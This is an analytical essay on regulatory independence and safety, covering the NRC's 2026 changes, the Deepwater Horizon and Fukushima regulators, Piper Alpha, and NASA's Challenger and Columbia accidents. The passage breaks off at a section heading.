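An independent review requires people who are able to do one. The NRC has been losing staff unusually fast, and the White House's 2027 budget would cut nearly 200 more jobs. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that those leaving were "the very senior, most experienced folks" and that interns and fellows would replace them. A new engineer can read another department's safety analysis but may not notice what it leaves out. The agency loses institutional memory when experienced staff leave, and faster reviews make that loss more dangerous.

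The White House has also gained more control over the agency's rules. AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence* objects that a separate 2025 order let the president's budget office oversee those rules. The institute also criticises the requirement that the NRC consult the Energy and Defense Departments about radiation limits. Consultation does no harm if the NRC can ignore the advice, but the budget office's oversight lets the president's staff press for changes before the public sees a rule.

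So far, the NRC has shown that it can still resist Trump on a question of science. It bases its radiation limits on the assumption that any dose raises the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. In his order, Trump called this assumption unscientific and told the NRC to reconsider it, and specifically to consider fixed limits instead. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop its rule that plants must keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", but to keep the existing dose limits. It said it had found no suitable alternative to the assumption, and that the evidence did not support the kind of fixed limit the order favoured.

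Reason's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Ignores Trump's Order To Revise Radiation Exposure Limits* accused the agency of only pretending to change, and cited researchers at Idaho National Laboratory who found little evidence of harm at low doses. Studies that cannot detect a small risk do not show that it is zero, though the researchers may be right that it is tiny. The order told the NRC only to consider fixed limits, so the agency did not defy it by refusing them. The NRC could still change its mind, because the rule is still a proposal.

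The clearest loss of independence is at the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whose outside experts raised the problem of melting cores in 1966. On 17 November 2026 the NRC published a rule that limits the committee to the reviews the NRC believes the law requires, with a focus on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. The rule will take effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December.

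According to The Vanguard USA (2026), the committee will no longer have to review licence renewals. It will also lose its regular review of the NRC's safety research and its right to propose a new rule and get an answer within 90 days. The NRC expects to save $16.1 million in total, an annualised saving of less than $400,000. Nieh said the change would direct the members' expertise where it matters most, and the committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported it.

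The committee will still examine new reactors, but it will have fewer chances to raise problems that no applicant or commissioner wants to discuss, such as the need for a research programme. Dropping the renewal reviews is a poor way to save time because they cover old plants, and Davis-Besse's reactor was 24 years old when workers found the hole.

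## Would separate agencies have prevented Deepwater Horizon and Fukushima?

Separate agencies alone would probably not have prevented either disaster. In April 2010 a well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the drilling rig *Deepwater Horizon*. Eleven months later a tsunami led to three meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. In both countries the safety regulator belonged to an organisation that also promoted the industry, and both governments responded by separating the two roles. The US Congress had done the same with the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, and had taken a milder step in 1996 when it removed the aviation regulator's duty to promote flying.

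There are good reasons to expect separate agencies to help, but the evidence for either separating or combining them is weaker than supporters suggest. In July 2026 the US Interior Department reversed much of its own reform, arguing that two agencies duplicated each other's work.

### Why attention drifts to the task people can measure

The main argument for separation holds even if everyone is honest and careful. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied a worker who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Rewarding the measured tasks makes him work harder, but it also draws his attention away from the others. They gave the example of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and writing.

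Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that if the unmeasured task is essential, the employer can do best by paying a fixed salary with no bonus. They assumed that an hour on either task takes the same effort, and that the worker will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

An offshore agency can count the leases it sells and the money it collects, but not the blowouts it prevents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such an agency has two officials who will each work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary. The public benefit is the total hours spent on leasing multiplied by the total hours spent on safety, so leasing is worth nothing without safety. If both officials split their time equally between the two tasks, the benefit is 40 × 40 = 1,600.

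Now the agency starts to promote people who lease more. Each official works 50 hours a week, all of them on leasing, because working on safety doesn't help him get promoted. The agency gets 25% more work, but the benefit falls to zero.

| Arrangement | Hours on leasing | Hours on safety | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agency, fixed salaries | 40 | 40 | 1,600 |
| One agency, rewards for leasing | 100 | 0 | 0 |
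| Two agencies, rewards for leasing only | 50 | 40 | 2,000 |
| The same two agencies, each official losing five hours to coordination | 45 | 35 | 1,575 |

With two agencies, the leasing official can be rewarded for leasing while the safety official works only on safety. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly concluded that easily measured tasks should go in one job and the rest in another, with stronger rewards in the first.

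The last row shows the case against separation. Inspectors need the leasing staff's knowledge of the rock under a site, and the leasing staff need to know which hazards the inspectors keep finding. If each official spends five hours a week finding out what the other knows, two agencies do slightly worse than one agency with fixed salaries. *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015) lists shared information and less duplication among the benefits of combining missions.

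Real officials are less extreme than this, since many care about safety and would work on it without reward. But the choice still depends on how strongly the politicians who oversee the agency reward production, and on how much each job relies on the other.

Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, argues that agencies neglect goals that are hard to measure when those goals interfere with ones that are easier to measure. He considers splitting an agency one remedy, but often an impractical one. Congress can instead keep the agency whole and give a second agency the right to comment on its decisions or block them. Commenting takes few resources but is easy to ignore, while a veto has more force but can lead to delay and lawsuits.

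### A test on 144 agencies

*Structured to Fail?*, Carrigan's 2012 Harvard dissertation, tested whether agencies that combine regulation with other work perform worse. Carrigan used scores from the Program Assessment Rating Tool, with which the White House budget office rated nearly every federal programme between 2002 and 2008. Part of the rating scored how far a programme had met its goals, from 0 to 100. Carrigan averaged these scores for 1,062 programmes across 144 agencies to give each agency a single score, giving more weight to better-funded programmes.

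Of these agencies, 38 ran at least one regulatory and one non-regulatory programme. They scored 47.9 on average, compared with 56.9 for the other 106. The gap was about 9.5 points after he allowed for an agency's funding and either its political leanings or its parent department. That is about a fifth of the mixed agencies' average score, and it is unlikely to be due to chance.

But the mixed agencies did not seem to be sacrificing regulation to their other work. Their regulatory programmes scored about the same as their other programmes (49.0 and 48.2). Carrigan also found from a staff survey that people in mixed agencies were slightly less sure how their work related to the agency's goals, but this explained only about 14% of the gap. He suspects that much of the rest comes from poor coordination. An agency may keep two conflicting jobs apart to avoid confusion, then struggle to make them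 work together.

A later study, Carrigan's *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), found that agencies with more programmes perform worse, largely because they are more likely to have to support and restrain the same people or firms. This conflict is closer to the usual worry about dual mandates. An agency that inspects mines and publishes maps, for example, has two jobs but does not have to support and restrain the same company.

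The scores are a weak measure of safety, and none of them measures accidents directly. Agencies set their goals in terms that examiners could check, so the scores might miss neglect of anything that can't be measured. The equal scores for regulation and other work therefore do not rule out the drift that Holmstrom and Milgrom described.

The scores may also be biased. George W. Bush's budget office gave higher scores to agencies with more conservative leanings. A difference in leanings as large as that between the Labor and Interior departments corresponded to a difference of about 11 points, more than the effect of mixing functions. Carrigan adjusted for this, but only roughly. *Government Reform, Political Ideology, and Administrative Burden* (2013) reports that managers in liberal agencies were more likely to find the scoring exercise a burden. Heinrich (2012) examined the scoring of 95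 health programmes and found that, among those that submitted evidence, most of it was internal and qualitative.

The comparison group is also small, since only 11 of the 144 agencies did nothing but regulate. They scored about 15 points higher than the mixed agencies, but with so few of them the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 30 points. Congress may also give mixed agencies harder jobs. Overall, Carrigan's work moderately supports the view that mixed agencies do worse, but it cannot show that splitting one would improve it.

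### Leasing, revenue and safety under one roof

Carrigan disputes the usual account of the most notorious mixed agency, the Minerals Management Service (MMS). The Interior Department created MMS in 1982 to handle leasing, safety and revenue, because dividing responsibility for offshore oil between two agencies had failed. The Bureau of Land Management and the US Geological Survey had coordinated badly, and the Survey had neglected to collect what companies owed the government.

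In the 1990s oil companies moved into much deeper water, where a damaged well is far harder to reach. According to the presidential commission that investigated the *Deepwater Horizon* disaster, MMS's budget reached its lowest point in 1996, just as deepwater development was beginning to expand rapidly. The agency also had trouble hiring engineers because the companies they would oversee paid much more.

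The last defence against a blowout was the blowout preventer, a tall stack of valves on the sea floor. If everything else fails, its shear rams, a pair of blades, should cut the drill pipe and seal the well. In 2002 consultants told MMS that shear rams had succeeded in workshop tests for five of seven rigs, but for three of six when working conditions were taken into account. MMS then required companies to show that their rams could cut the pipe they planned to use. But it failed to enforce this requirement for BP's Macondo well. The MMS engineer who approved the permit later testified that he had not asked for this proof.

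On 20 April 2010 the *Deepwater Horizon* was finishing the Macondo well in about 5,000 feet of water. A pressure test showed that the cement at the bottom had not sealed the well, but the crew misread the result. MMS had no rule requiring this test or explaining how to judge it. Oil and gas rushed up to the rig and exploded, killing 11 workers. The shear rams failed to seal the well because the pipe had buckled and moved off centre. About 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped over the next three months.

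Even if MMS had demanded the missing proof, BP might still have passed, because the rule concerned whether the rams were strong enough to cut the pipe, and nobody had required a test with the pipe off centre. A good rule about the pressure test would have had a better chance of preventing the disaster, because the crew still had time to act when they misread the test.

### Did the agency's structure cause the failure?

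Interior Secretary Ken Salazar thought structure was a large part of the problem. On 19 May 2010, while the well was still leaking, he announced that he would break up MMS because it had "three distinct and conflicting missions".

Carrigan thinks the conflict between revenue and safety had much less to do with Deepwater Horizon than people believe. MMS had put them in separate divisions, with different staff, because combining them had caused trouble at the Geological Survey. He went through years of budgets and congressional hearings and concluded that they did not support the idea that collecting revenue had crowded out safety. MMS's worst scandal was on the revenue side, where employees accepted gifts from oil companies and some had sex and used drugs with industry staff. But inspectors in Louisiana had also accepted gifts, so poor discipline was not confined to the revenue staff.

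Leasing and safety were much closer together, in the same division. Carrigan accepts that this made it easier for MMS to put development ahead of safety, but he thinks it did so mainly because politicians and the public wanted more oil, particularly when fuel was expensive. On 31 March 2010, less than three weeks before the blowout, President Obama proposed opening more of the coast to drilling. An independent safety agency would have faced the same pressure from the president, Congress and motorists.

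This is a good argument that the agency's structure wasn't the only cause, but it doesn't show that the structure was harmless. In the example of the two officials, the rewards for leasing come from outside the agency, and they do damage because the same people also do the safety work. After the spill, some MMS scientists complained that the agency had not sufficiently considered their warnings about environmental risk when it leased certain tracts. The head of a separate agency could also have been overruled, but only by the secretary, and other people would have been more likely to hear about it.

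MMS's more basic problem was that it did not know enough about deepwater wells. Moving the same inspectors to a new agency would not have taught them how to read a pressure test. A separate agency might have argued harder for money to hire experts, but Congress would have had to approve it.

### What followed the American split

The Interior Department moved revenue collection to a new office in October 2010. A year later it gave leasing to the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management and safety to the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement. The separation was incomplete because both bureaus answered to the same assistant secretary, and the scientists who assessed environmental risk stayed with leasing. Obama's commission had wanted a safety agency whose director served a fixed term and had more protection from political pressure.

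The reform also brought stricter rules on well design, blowout preventers and safety management. The safety bureau issued a demanding rule on well control in 2016 under Obama, relaxed parts of it in 2019 under President Donald Trump, and tightened it again in 2023 under President Joe Biden. The bureau had no leasing duties in any of those years, which fits Carrigan's view that political pressure can reach a regulator whatever its structure. Some of the changes may have been justified on technical grounds, but the engineering evidence is unlikely to have reversed twice in seven years.

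In 2016 the GAO, Congress's auditor, found that years of restructuring had brought only limited progress in the safety bureau's investigations, environmental compliance and enforcement. The bureau was still using investigation procedures from before the spill.

American waters have not had another blowout on the scale of Deepwater Horizon since the 2011 split, but this is very weak evidence that the reform worked. The previous famous blowout in federal waters was off Santa Barbara, California, in 1969. If disasters of this kind happen about once in 40 years, there would be a roughly 70% chance of none in the 15 years after the split even if nothing had improved. Counts of smaller accidents are more useful, but new equipment, new rules and changes in the amount of drilling also affected them in those years.

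### The reunion of 2026

On 10 July 2026 the Interior Department merged the two bureaus into the Marine Minerals Administration. The department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* puts leasing, environmental review and safety under one director but keeps revenue collection separate. All existing regulations remain in force.

The department's main reason for merging the two bureaus is efficiency. They had duplicate managers and computer systems, and many of their offices were already in the same cities. Officials say a single agency can use its experts more flexibly and consider safety at every stage, from leasing a site to removing the equipment. They also say it will help the government expand energy and mineral production. The department's *Transition to the Marine Minerals Administration* promises "no regulatory rollbacks" and no disruption to inspections.

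The order also argues that company failures, not "organizational deficiencies" at MMS, caused the *Deepwater Horizon* disaster. The companies' failures were largely the cause, since BP and its contractors designed the well, poured the cement and misread the test. But regulators exist to catch such failures, and Obama's commission heavily criticised MMS's oversight. The order also argues that the split is no longer needed because of reforms the department made after it, but even if those reforms are good, someone still has to enforce them.

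Industry representatives had wanted this change for a long time. In Rigzone's *DOI Plans to Merge BSEE, BOEM*, Erik Milito, president of the National Ocean Industries Association, says that two agencies administering the same law can cause inconsistencies and delays. *Lawmakers greet remarriage of offshore energy agencies with concern, shrugs* (Stevenson, 2026) reports a similar view from Senator John Cornyn of Texas, who thought officials should consider safety when they sell leases anyway. This coordination argument is reasonable, but a leasing agency can require its staff to consult the safety inspectors without the two agencies merging.

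Ryan Zinke, who considered the same merger as interior secretary in Trump's first term, told Stevenson that with two chains of command someone still has to make the decision, and that one agency could make it faster. He is probably right about speed, but a dispute between leasing and safety now ends with a director responsible for both, so the secretary and the public may never learn of it.

Richard Lazarus, a Harvard law professor who was executive director of Obama's commission, called the merger a "stunning reversal" of its recommendations. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts worried about one agency both issuing permits and policing safety, and that concern applies here. He also warned against letting the agency that collects royalties oversee safety, which is partly mistaken because the order keeps royalties separate. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports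 that people who investigated offshore regulation after the spill also see a risk to safety and the environment.

The merger comes at a bad time if Holmstrom and Milgrom are right. Congress has ordered 30 lease sales in the Gulf and six in Alaska over the coming decades (Schuler 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*). A director can easily show whether he has held a lease sale. He can also count inspections, but the count doesn't measure whether inspectors understood what they were looking at. In 2025 the government carried out 11,980 inspections of oil and gas structures, about nine for each structure standing.

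The new agency's first announcements were mostly about development. Within a week of the order, it released a proposed notice for the first sale of offshore critical minerals, according to Schuler (2026), in *Trump Administration Advances First Offshore Critical Minerals Lease Sale*. In August it proposed changes to the safety rules for exploring in the Arctic, according to Oil & Gas Online's *Department Of The Interior Proposes Targeted Updates To Arctic Exploratory Drilling Rule*. The department says it will maintain strong oversight there. A separate safety bureau relaxed rules in 2019, so this proposal alone is not evidence that the merger has weakened safety.

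Two days before the order, Democrats in Congress asked the GAO to investigate whether the merger would undermine the reforms of 2010 and 2011. Northey and Stevenson (2026), in *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, quote their concern that the merger was "collapsing the firewall" between development and safety. The order gives the new director nine months to settle the agency's structure and a year to report on his work to expand and modernise inspections. An audit before then could examine the plans and staffing, but few results. It would be most useful to check whether the head of safety can stop a project without the consent of the people who leased the site.

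### Fukushima and the regulator inside the ministry

Japan had a clearer dual mandate. Its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. Officials routinely moved between the agency and the rest of the ministry, so an official who was strict with the industry one year might be working to help it the next.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the power grid. Backup generators started, but less than an hour later a tsunami about 15 metres high flooded the site and disabled most of them. Without power, the cooling systems failed and three reactor cores melted.

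An independent commission appointed by the Japanese parliament reported in July 2012 that the accident was man-made. It found that the regulator and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. In 2008 TEPCO engineers calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 metres, compared with the plant's official estimate of 5.7 metres. Managers asked an engineering society to study the question further and did not give the regulator the higher figure until 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

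TEPCO could hide this calculation, but the regulator had other reasons to act. In 2002 a government research body warned that a large tsunami earthquake could happen off Fukushima. In 2006 new safety guidelines required owners to reassess whether their plants could withstand earthquakes and tsunamis. TEPCO was supposed to finish by 2009 but privately moved the date to 2016, and the regulator did not force it to go faster. The commission concluded that the regulator lacked independence and expertise, and that the companies had effectively come to control their own regulation.

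Before the Fukushima accident, Japan had something like a separate regulator. The Nuclear Safety Commission reviewed the regulator's work from outside the ministry and had no duty to promote nuclear power. In the early 1990s the commission considered whether plants should prepare for a long loss of electricity, and asked the power companies to help write the explanation of why plants did not need to. The commission had few experts of its own and weak legal powers, so it fell well short of an independent regulator. But it shows that an agency can be outside the promoting ministry and still depend on the industry for what it knows.

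The Onagawa nuclear plant had the same regulator as Fukushima and was closer to the earthquake, but it survived a tsunami of about 13 metres, mainly because its owner had built it on higher ground. A company that takes a danger seriously can make up for a weak regulator, but the people who live near a plant cannot choose which company owns it.

It is also uncertain how much a firm order would have achieved. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the government was not liable for the accident, because a sea wall based on the 2008 calculation would probably not have stopped the much larger tsunami that came. One judge dissented, arguing that the government could also have made TEPCO waterproof the buildings. His argument is strong because waterproof rooms for the generators and electrical equipment would have been cheaper than a wall and useful against waves from any direction. A regulator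 willing and skilled enough to demand them in 2006 might well have prevented the meltdowns. Separation could have increased the regulator's willingness more than its skill.

In September 2012 Japan created the Nuclear Regulation Authority, attached to the environment ministry. Its five commissioners need parliament's approval, and its senior staff may not go back to ministries that promote nuclear power. It issued stricter rules in 2013, and well under half of the 54 reactors Japan had before the accident have run since. In 2024 it made its first formal refusal under the new rules, when it did not let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because there might be an active fault underneath. The decision shows that the authority can refuse the owner of a finished plant.

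These decisions are evidence of independence, but they don't measure safety directly. Serious accidents are too rare to provide that measure, and a closed reactor would have had few accidents under any regulator. There are also signs of political pressure. In 2023 parliament moved the decision on how long reactors may operate to the economy ministry, while the authority kept the job of checking whether old reactors are safe. One of the five commissioners voted against the authority's part in the change and complained that it was not based on new scientific findings.

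### Piper Alpha and the move to a new inspectorate

Britain separated offshore safety from oil production long before the United States did. In 1980 an official committee had considered whether the Department of Energy should lose its responsibility for safety, since it also wanted more oil from the North Sea. Most members recommended letting the department keep it. Two trade unionists dissented and wanted the Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace regulator, to take over.

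On 6 July 1988 workers on the Piper Alpha platform removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance. The night crew did not know it was missing and started the pump. Gas condensate leaked and exploded, and pipelines from neighbouring platforms fed the fire. The disaster killed 167 people. A government inspector had visited the platform the month before and had not noticed that the system for telling crews about maintenance was working badly.

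Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in 1990. He thought such inspections were too superficial to test whether a platform was safe. He recommended moving safety to the Health and Safety Executive, largely because it had experience of the kind of regulation he wanted. Under his system, a company has to write a safety case, which sets out what could go badly wrong on a platform and how the company will prevent it or get people off alive. The company may not operate the platform until the regulator accepts the safety case.

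The Executive took over in 1991 and the safety-case rules followed a year later. Since then, no British platform has had a disaster like Piper Alpha, and the deadliest offshore accidents have been helicopter crashes, which the aviation regulator oversees. But the new regulator and the new rules arrived almost together, after Piper Alpha had frightened every company in the North Sea, so nobody can work out how much of the improvement came from separation.

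Britain at least has better data than the other two countries. On Cullen's recommendation, the Executive has recorded oil and gas leaks in detail since October 1992. Leaks are much more common than explosions, so they give earlier warning that standards are falling. The record begins after the transfer, so it can't be used to compare the new regulator with the old one, but it can help to show whether the new one is getting worse. The Executive has also published unwelcome findings about the industry. In 2007, after inspecting about 100 installations, it reported that companies had let maintenance of safety equipment slip on many of them.

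## Why did NASA repeat its mistakes after reforming itself?

NASA lost crews in 1967, 1986 and 2003, and reformed its safety work after each accident. Most of the engineering repairs lasted, but NASA was much worse at keeping its safety staff, their independence, and the habit of treating surprises as warnings. These cost money every year and seemed less necessary after each successful flight. NASA also had no outside regulator for its spacecraft, so the managers who set the launch schedule also decided whether keeping to it was safe.

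### The Apollo fire and the safety panel

On 27 January 1967 three astronauts were rehearsing a countdown on the launch pad when their Apollo capsule caught fire. Technicians had filled the cabin with pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, which made ordinary materials burn fiercely. The hatch opened inwards, so the rising pressure held it shut, and all three men died.

Engineers knew that fire spreads faster in pure oxygen. An executive at General Electric, one of the contractors, had written to the manager of the Apollo spacecraft about the danger a few months earlier. But NASA had used pure oxygen safely in its previous capsules, and managers did not class the rehearsal as hazardous because the rocket had no fuel in it.

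NASA fitted a hatch that opened outwards in seconds, replaced much of the flammable material and added nitrogen to the cabin air on the pad. Congress also created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) describes a group of up to nine people, four of whom could come from NASA, that could advise but not give orders. By 1974 the panel had decided to look at management more broadly. It later examined the shuttle's tyres, brakes and fuel tank, but the Commission found no sign that the panel had studied the joint whose failure destroyed *Challenger*.

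A second group, the Crew Safety Panel, brought together engineers, managers and astronauts. It met 24 times between 1974 and 1978, but NASA had intended it only for design and testing, and it stopped operating around 1980. The Commission wrote that after that the shuttle programme "had no focal point for flight safety".

### A joint that opened under pressure

*Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked from one of the two solid-fuel boosters. Each booster was a stack of steel segments, and two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, sealed every joint. The second ring was a backup for the first.

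The booster joint's design was suspect before the shuttle flew. In 1977 the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, filled a booster case with water under pressure and found that the joint opened when it should have closed. Thiokol did not think this mattered much. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, thought it "unacceptable" to leave the design alone. He drafted two memos of protest, which his branch chief sent to superiors in 1978 and 1979. The Rogers Commission found no reply to either.

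Marshall's managers accepted in 1982, after more tests, that the second ring might not seal once the joint had opened. NASA's rules required a backup, so in March 1983 the agency waived that requirement for the joint. Two officials indicated to the Commission that NASA had approved the waiver so that the sixth shuttle flight could go ahead the following week. The official who signed it denied any connection between the waiver and the flight. Several managers still believed that the backup would nearly always work, and five weeks after the accident some of Marshall's paperwork still listed the joint as having a backup.

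The next table, drawn from the Commission's flight-by-flight record, counts the flights before *Challenger*'s last on which inspectors found heat marks, erosion or escaped gas at an O-ring. Field joints connect the booster's segments, and one of them failed on *Challenger*. Nozzle joints are at the bottom of the booster.

| Shuttle flights | Flights with boosters recovered | Signs of trouble at a field joint | Signs of trouble at a field or nozzle joint |
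|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 (April 1981 to December 1983) | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| 10–24 (February 1984 to January 1986) | 15 | 6 | 12 |

A safety check may have caused much of the increase. Technicians blew air into the joint to test the rings for leaks, and over time raised the pressure from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. The higher pressure could blow holes in the putty that protected the rings, letting hot gas through during launch.

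Nobody in the safety offices plotted the trend in O-ring damage. Wiley Bunn, who ran quality assurance at Marshall, told the Rogers Commission that if they had, "the data just jumps off the page at you". The Commission found that the first damage, from November 1981, did not come up in any flight readiness review until March 1984.

### Who was watching?

NASA's chief engineer was responsible for safety across the agency and had 20 staff. One of them spent 25% of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent 10%. At Marshall, the head of reliability and quality reported to the director whose engineers were developing the hardware. The reliability and quality staff there shrank as the number of flights grew.

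NASA's centres also began to share less information. Until 1983 Marshall had to report most of its problems to the shuttle programme's managers at the Johnson Space Center in Houston. That year Johnson dropped most of this requirement. The change came from Johnson's director of safety, who later said the old reports were not productive now that the shuttle was "operational", a label NASA had given it after only four test flights.

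### Vaughan's account, step by step

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that most of the people involved did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. She called the process that misled them the normalization of deviance. It begins when something departs from what the designers expected, such as hot gas touching a ring that it should never reach. Engineers formally record the problem as a risk, study it and find a reason to think it tolerable, and reviewers accept that reasoning. The shuttle then returns safely, which seems to confirm that they were right. The damage they accepted is now considered normal, and only worse damage causes alarm.

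The O-ring problem followed this sequence closely. After the tenth flight, Thiokol calculated that hot gas could erode a ring to a depth of at most 0.090 inches. A ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed in the laboratory, so NASA kept flying on a margin of 0.005 inches.

In April 1985 a nozzle ring eroded by 0.171 inches, compared with a predicted maximum of 0.070. The backup ring behind it eroded eight times as much as predicted. The prediction was part of the case for flying, so its failure should have reopened the question of whether to fly. Marshall formally barred further launches, but its booster manager then waived the bar for every flight up to *Challenger*'s last. Nobody at Marshall told Houston or headquarters that the bar existed.

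Like the early reactors' good record, each safe return was weaker evidence of safety than it felt. Even if each flight had a one in 50 chance of disaster, the shuttle would have had a 62% chance of completing its first 24 flights safely (0.98^24 ≈ 0.62).

### The teleconference

On the evening of 27 January 1986, with a freezing night forecast in Florida, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching in a teleconference with NASA. Cold rubber is stiff and slow to fill a gap. The coldest earlier flight, with the rings at 53 degrees Fahrenheit, had some of the worst leakage. The engineers wanted to wait until the rings were at least that warm.

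Marshall's managers challenged the evidence, partly because gas had also leaked on a flight at 75 degrees. Thiokol asked for a break to talk in private, during which one of its senior managers urged the head of engineering to think like a manager. The senior managers then overruled their engineers and told NASA to go ahead. Nobody had thought to invite NASA's safety staff to the discussion, and the people with the final say over the launch never heard about the argument.

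The evidence was stronger than it looked that night, because the discussion dealt mostly with flights that had suffered damage. Extracts from the Commission's report in the Los Angeles Times (1986) also include the undamaged flights. Four of the 21 launches at 61 degrees or warmer had trouble at these joints, as did all of the colder launches. The Commission's table lists three of those colder launches before *Challenger*'s last. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all three would be among the seven flights with trouble is about 2%. Three flights are not many, and investigators picked the 61-degree line afterwards, but this was a good reason to wait for a warmer day.

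### Was it culture or plain pressure?

Critics think Vaughan was too kind to the managers. The sociologist Charles Perrow objected that she mistook an exercise of power for an effect of culture. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their minds to accommodate a major customer, and described "unrelenting pressure" from the flight schedule.

Not everyone saw the O-ring damage as normal. The Online Ethics Center reproduces memos from two Thiokol engineers, Arnold Thompson and Roger Boisjoly. Thompson proposed thicker O-rings and other quick changes "to reduce flight risks". Boisjoly warned in July 1985 that a joint failure could kill a crew.

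Vaughan argued that people at NASA had absorbed the schedule pressure so thoroughly that meeting the schedule felt like part of doing the job properly. Marshall's managers were used to demanding hard numbers, and they thought they were being rigorous when they did so the night before Challenger's launch. But contractors normally had to prove that the shuttle was safe to fly, and this time Thiokol had to prove that it was unsafe. The inspector general who investigated the Davis-Besse reactor made a similar complaint about the nuclear regulator's staff.

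Vaughan's theory best explains why the joint was still flying in 1986, after so many people had seen the damage. Pressure better explains the final night, when managers overruled engineers who had recognised the danger. The difference matters for reform, because people who have stopped noticing a danger need an outsider to look at the evidence, while engineers who have noticed it need someone with the power to stop the launch.

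### What became of the reforms after *Challenger*

NASA redesigned the joint, adding a third O-ring, heaters and a metal lip that kept the gap from opening. No booster joint failed in the 110 shuttle launches that followed.

The Commission also recommended a safety office with direct authority throughout the agency. NASA created one at headquarters under George Rodney, who came from an aerospace company and reported directly to the agency's head. Rodney's office set out general lessons for current and future programmes in *Lessons Learned From Challenger* (1988).

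By 2003 the office was much weaker than the Commission had intended. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that the office had no direct authority over safety staff elsewhere in NASA, who still depended on funding from the programmes they checked. In the decade before the accident, the shuttle programme lost about 40% of its purchasing power. Its workforce, including contractors, fell from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002.

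The reasoning behind the cuts was familiar from 1983. In 1995 a review led by Christopher Kraft, a former flight director, called the shuttle mature and reliable. It recommended a smaller safety organisation and held that this would not reduce safety. But the shuttle had flown fewer than 80 times by then, which is very little experience for such a complicated machine. Some of the staff who left may still have been doing unnecessary work.

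### *Columbia* and the foam

On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off *Columbia*'s external fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing. Sixteen days later, during re-entry, hot gas entered through the hole and the shuttle broke apart, killing the seven astronauts aboard. Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager, was waiting with their families at the landing strip. He recalls in NPR's *Total Failure* (2017) that there had been "a kind of party atmosphere".

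NASA's own specifications did not allow the tank to shed debris that could damage the shuttle. But foam had come off on at least 65 of the 79 flights with clear enough pictures to tell. Managers had come to see this as an acceptable abnormality, according to The Vindicator's *NASA culture at fault*. After most flights, the foam loss only meant replacing some damaged tiles.

In October 2002 foam from the same part of the tank hit one of *Atlantis*'s boosters. Managers asked engineers to find out why, but let the deadline slip until after *Columbia*'s launch. They flew another shuttle, *Endeavour*, in the meantime.

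Engineers saw the strike on film the day after *Columbia*'s launch, but the pictures were too blurred to show the damage. Over the next week, NASA and contractor staff tried three times to get images of the wing from military satellites or telescopes. Hale made one of these requests. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, cancelled the effort after she could not find anyone with a formal requirement for the images. The engineers still wanted them but did not tell her directly.

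Without pictures, engineers estimated the damage with a computer program that its makers had tested only on much smaller pieces of debris. Months later, investigators fired foam at a wing panel and made a hole about 16 inches across. NASA concluded that if it had found the damage early, *Atlantis* might just have reached *Columbia*'s crew in time, though the rescue would have been very risky.

The board found in its chapter *The Accident's Organizational Causes* that safety staff often accepted critical risks without supporting evidence, even when they had the tools to get it. NASA had assured the board that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem, but the board concluded that this "did not reflect reality". The Center for Public Integrity quotes the board's conclusion that schedule pressure and "a silent safety program" had returned to NASA.

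Part of this resemblance to *Challenger* may come from the investigators. Vaughan joined the board's staff and helped write the chapter comparing the accidents, so the board's agreement with her theory does not independently confirm it. But the cuts, the cancelled requests for images and the record of foam strikes do not depend on her theory. NASA had remembered the lesson about booster joints but not the more general lesson that it should investigate damage it did not expect.

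### After *Columbia*

The board made 29 recommendations, and NASA had to carry out 15 of them before the shuttle flew again, Warwick reported in FlightGlobal. The board wanted engineers outside the shuttle programme to control technical standards, and cited the Navy's submarine programme as a model. NASA gave its engineers a separate chain of command and set up a centre for independent tests and analysis. All members of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel resigned in September 2003. Under a 2005 law, the panel reports every year to Congress as well as to NASA.

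When *Discovery* flew in July 2005, a large piece of foam came off the tank again. It missed the shuttle, but NASA stopped flying for a year and changed the tank. Crews on later flights also inspected the heat shield in orbit. The shuttle made 22 flights after *Columbia* without losing anyone, and retired in 2011. This was an improvement, but the accident was still recent and NASA knew the shuttle would soon retire, so the reforms were never tested by another 17 years of success.

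### How fast do organisations forget?

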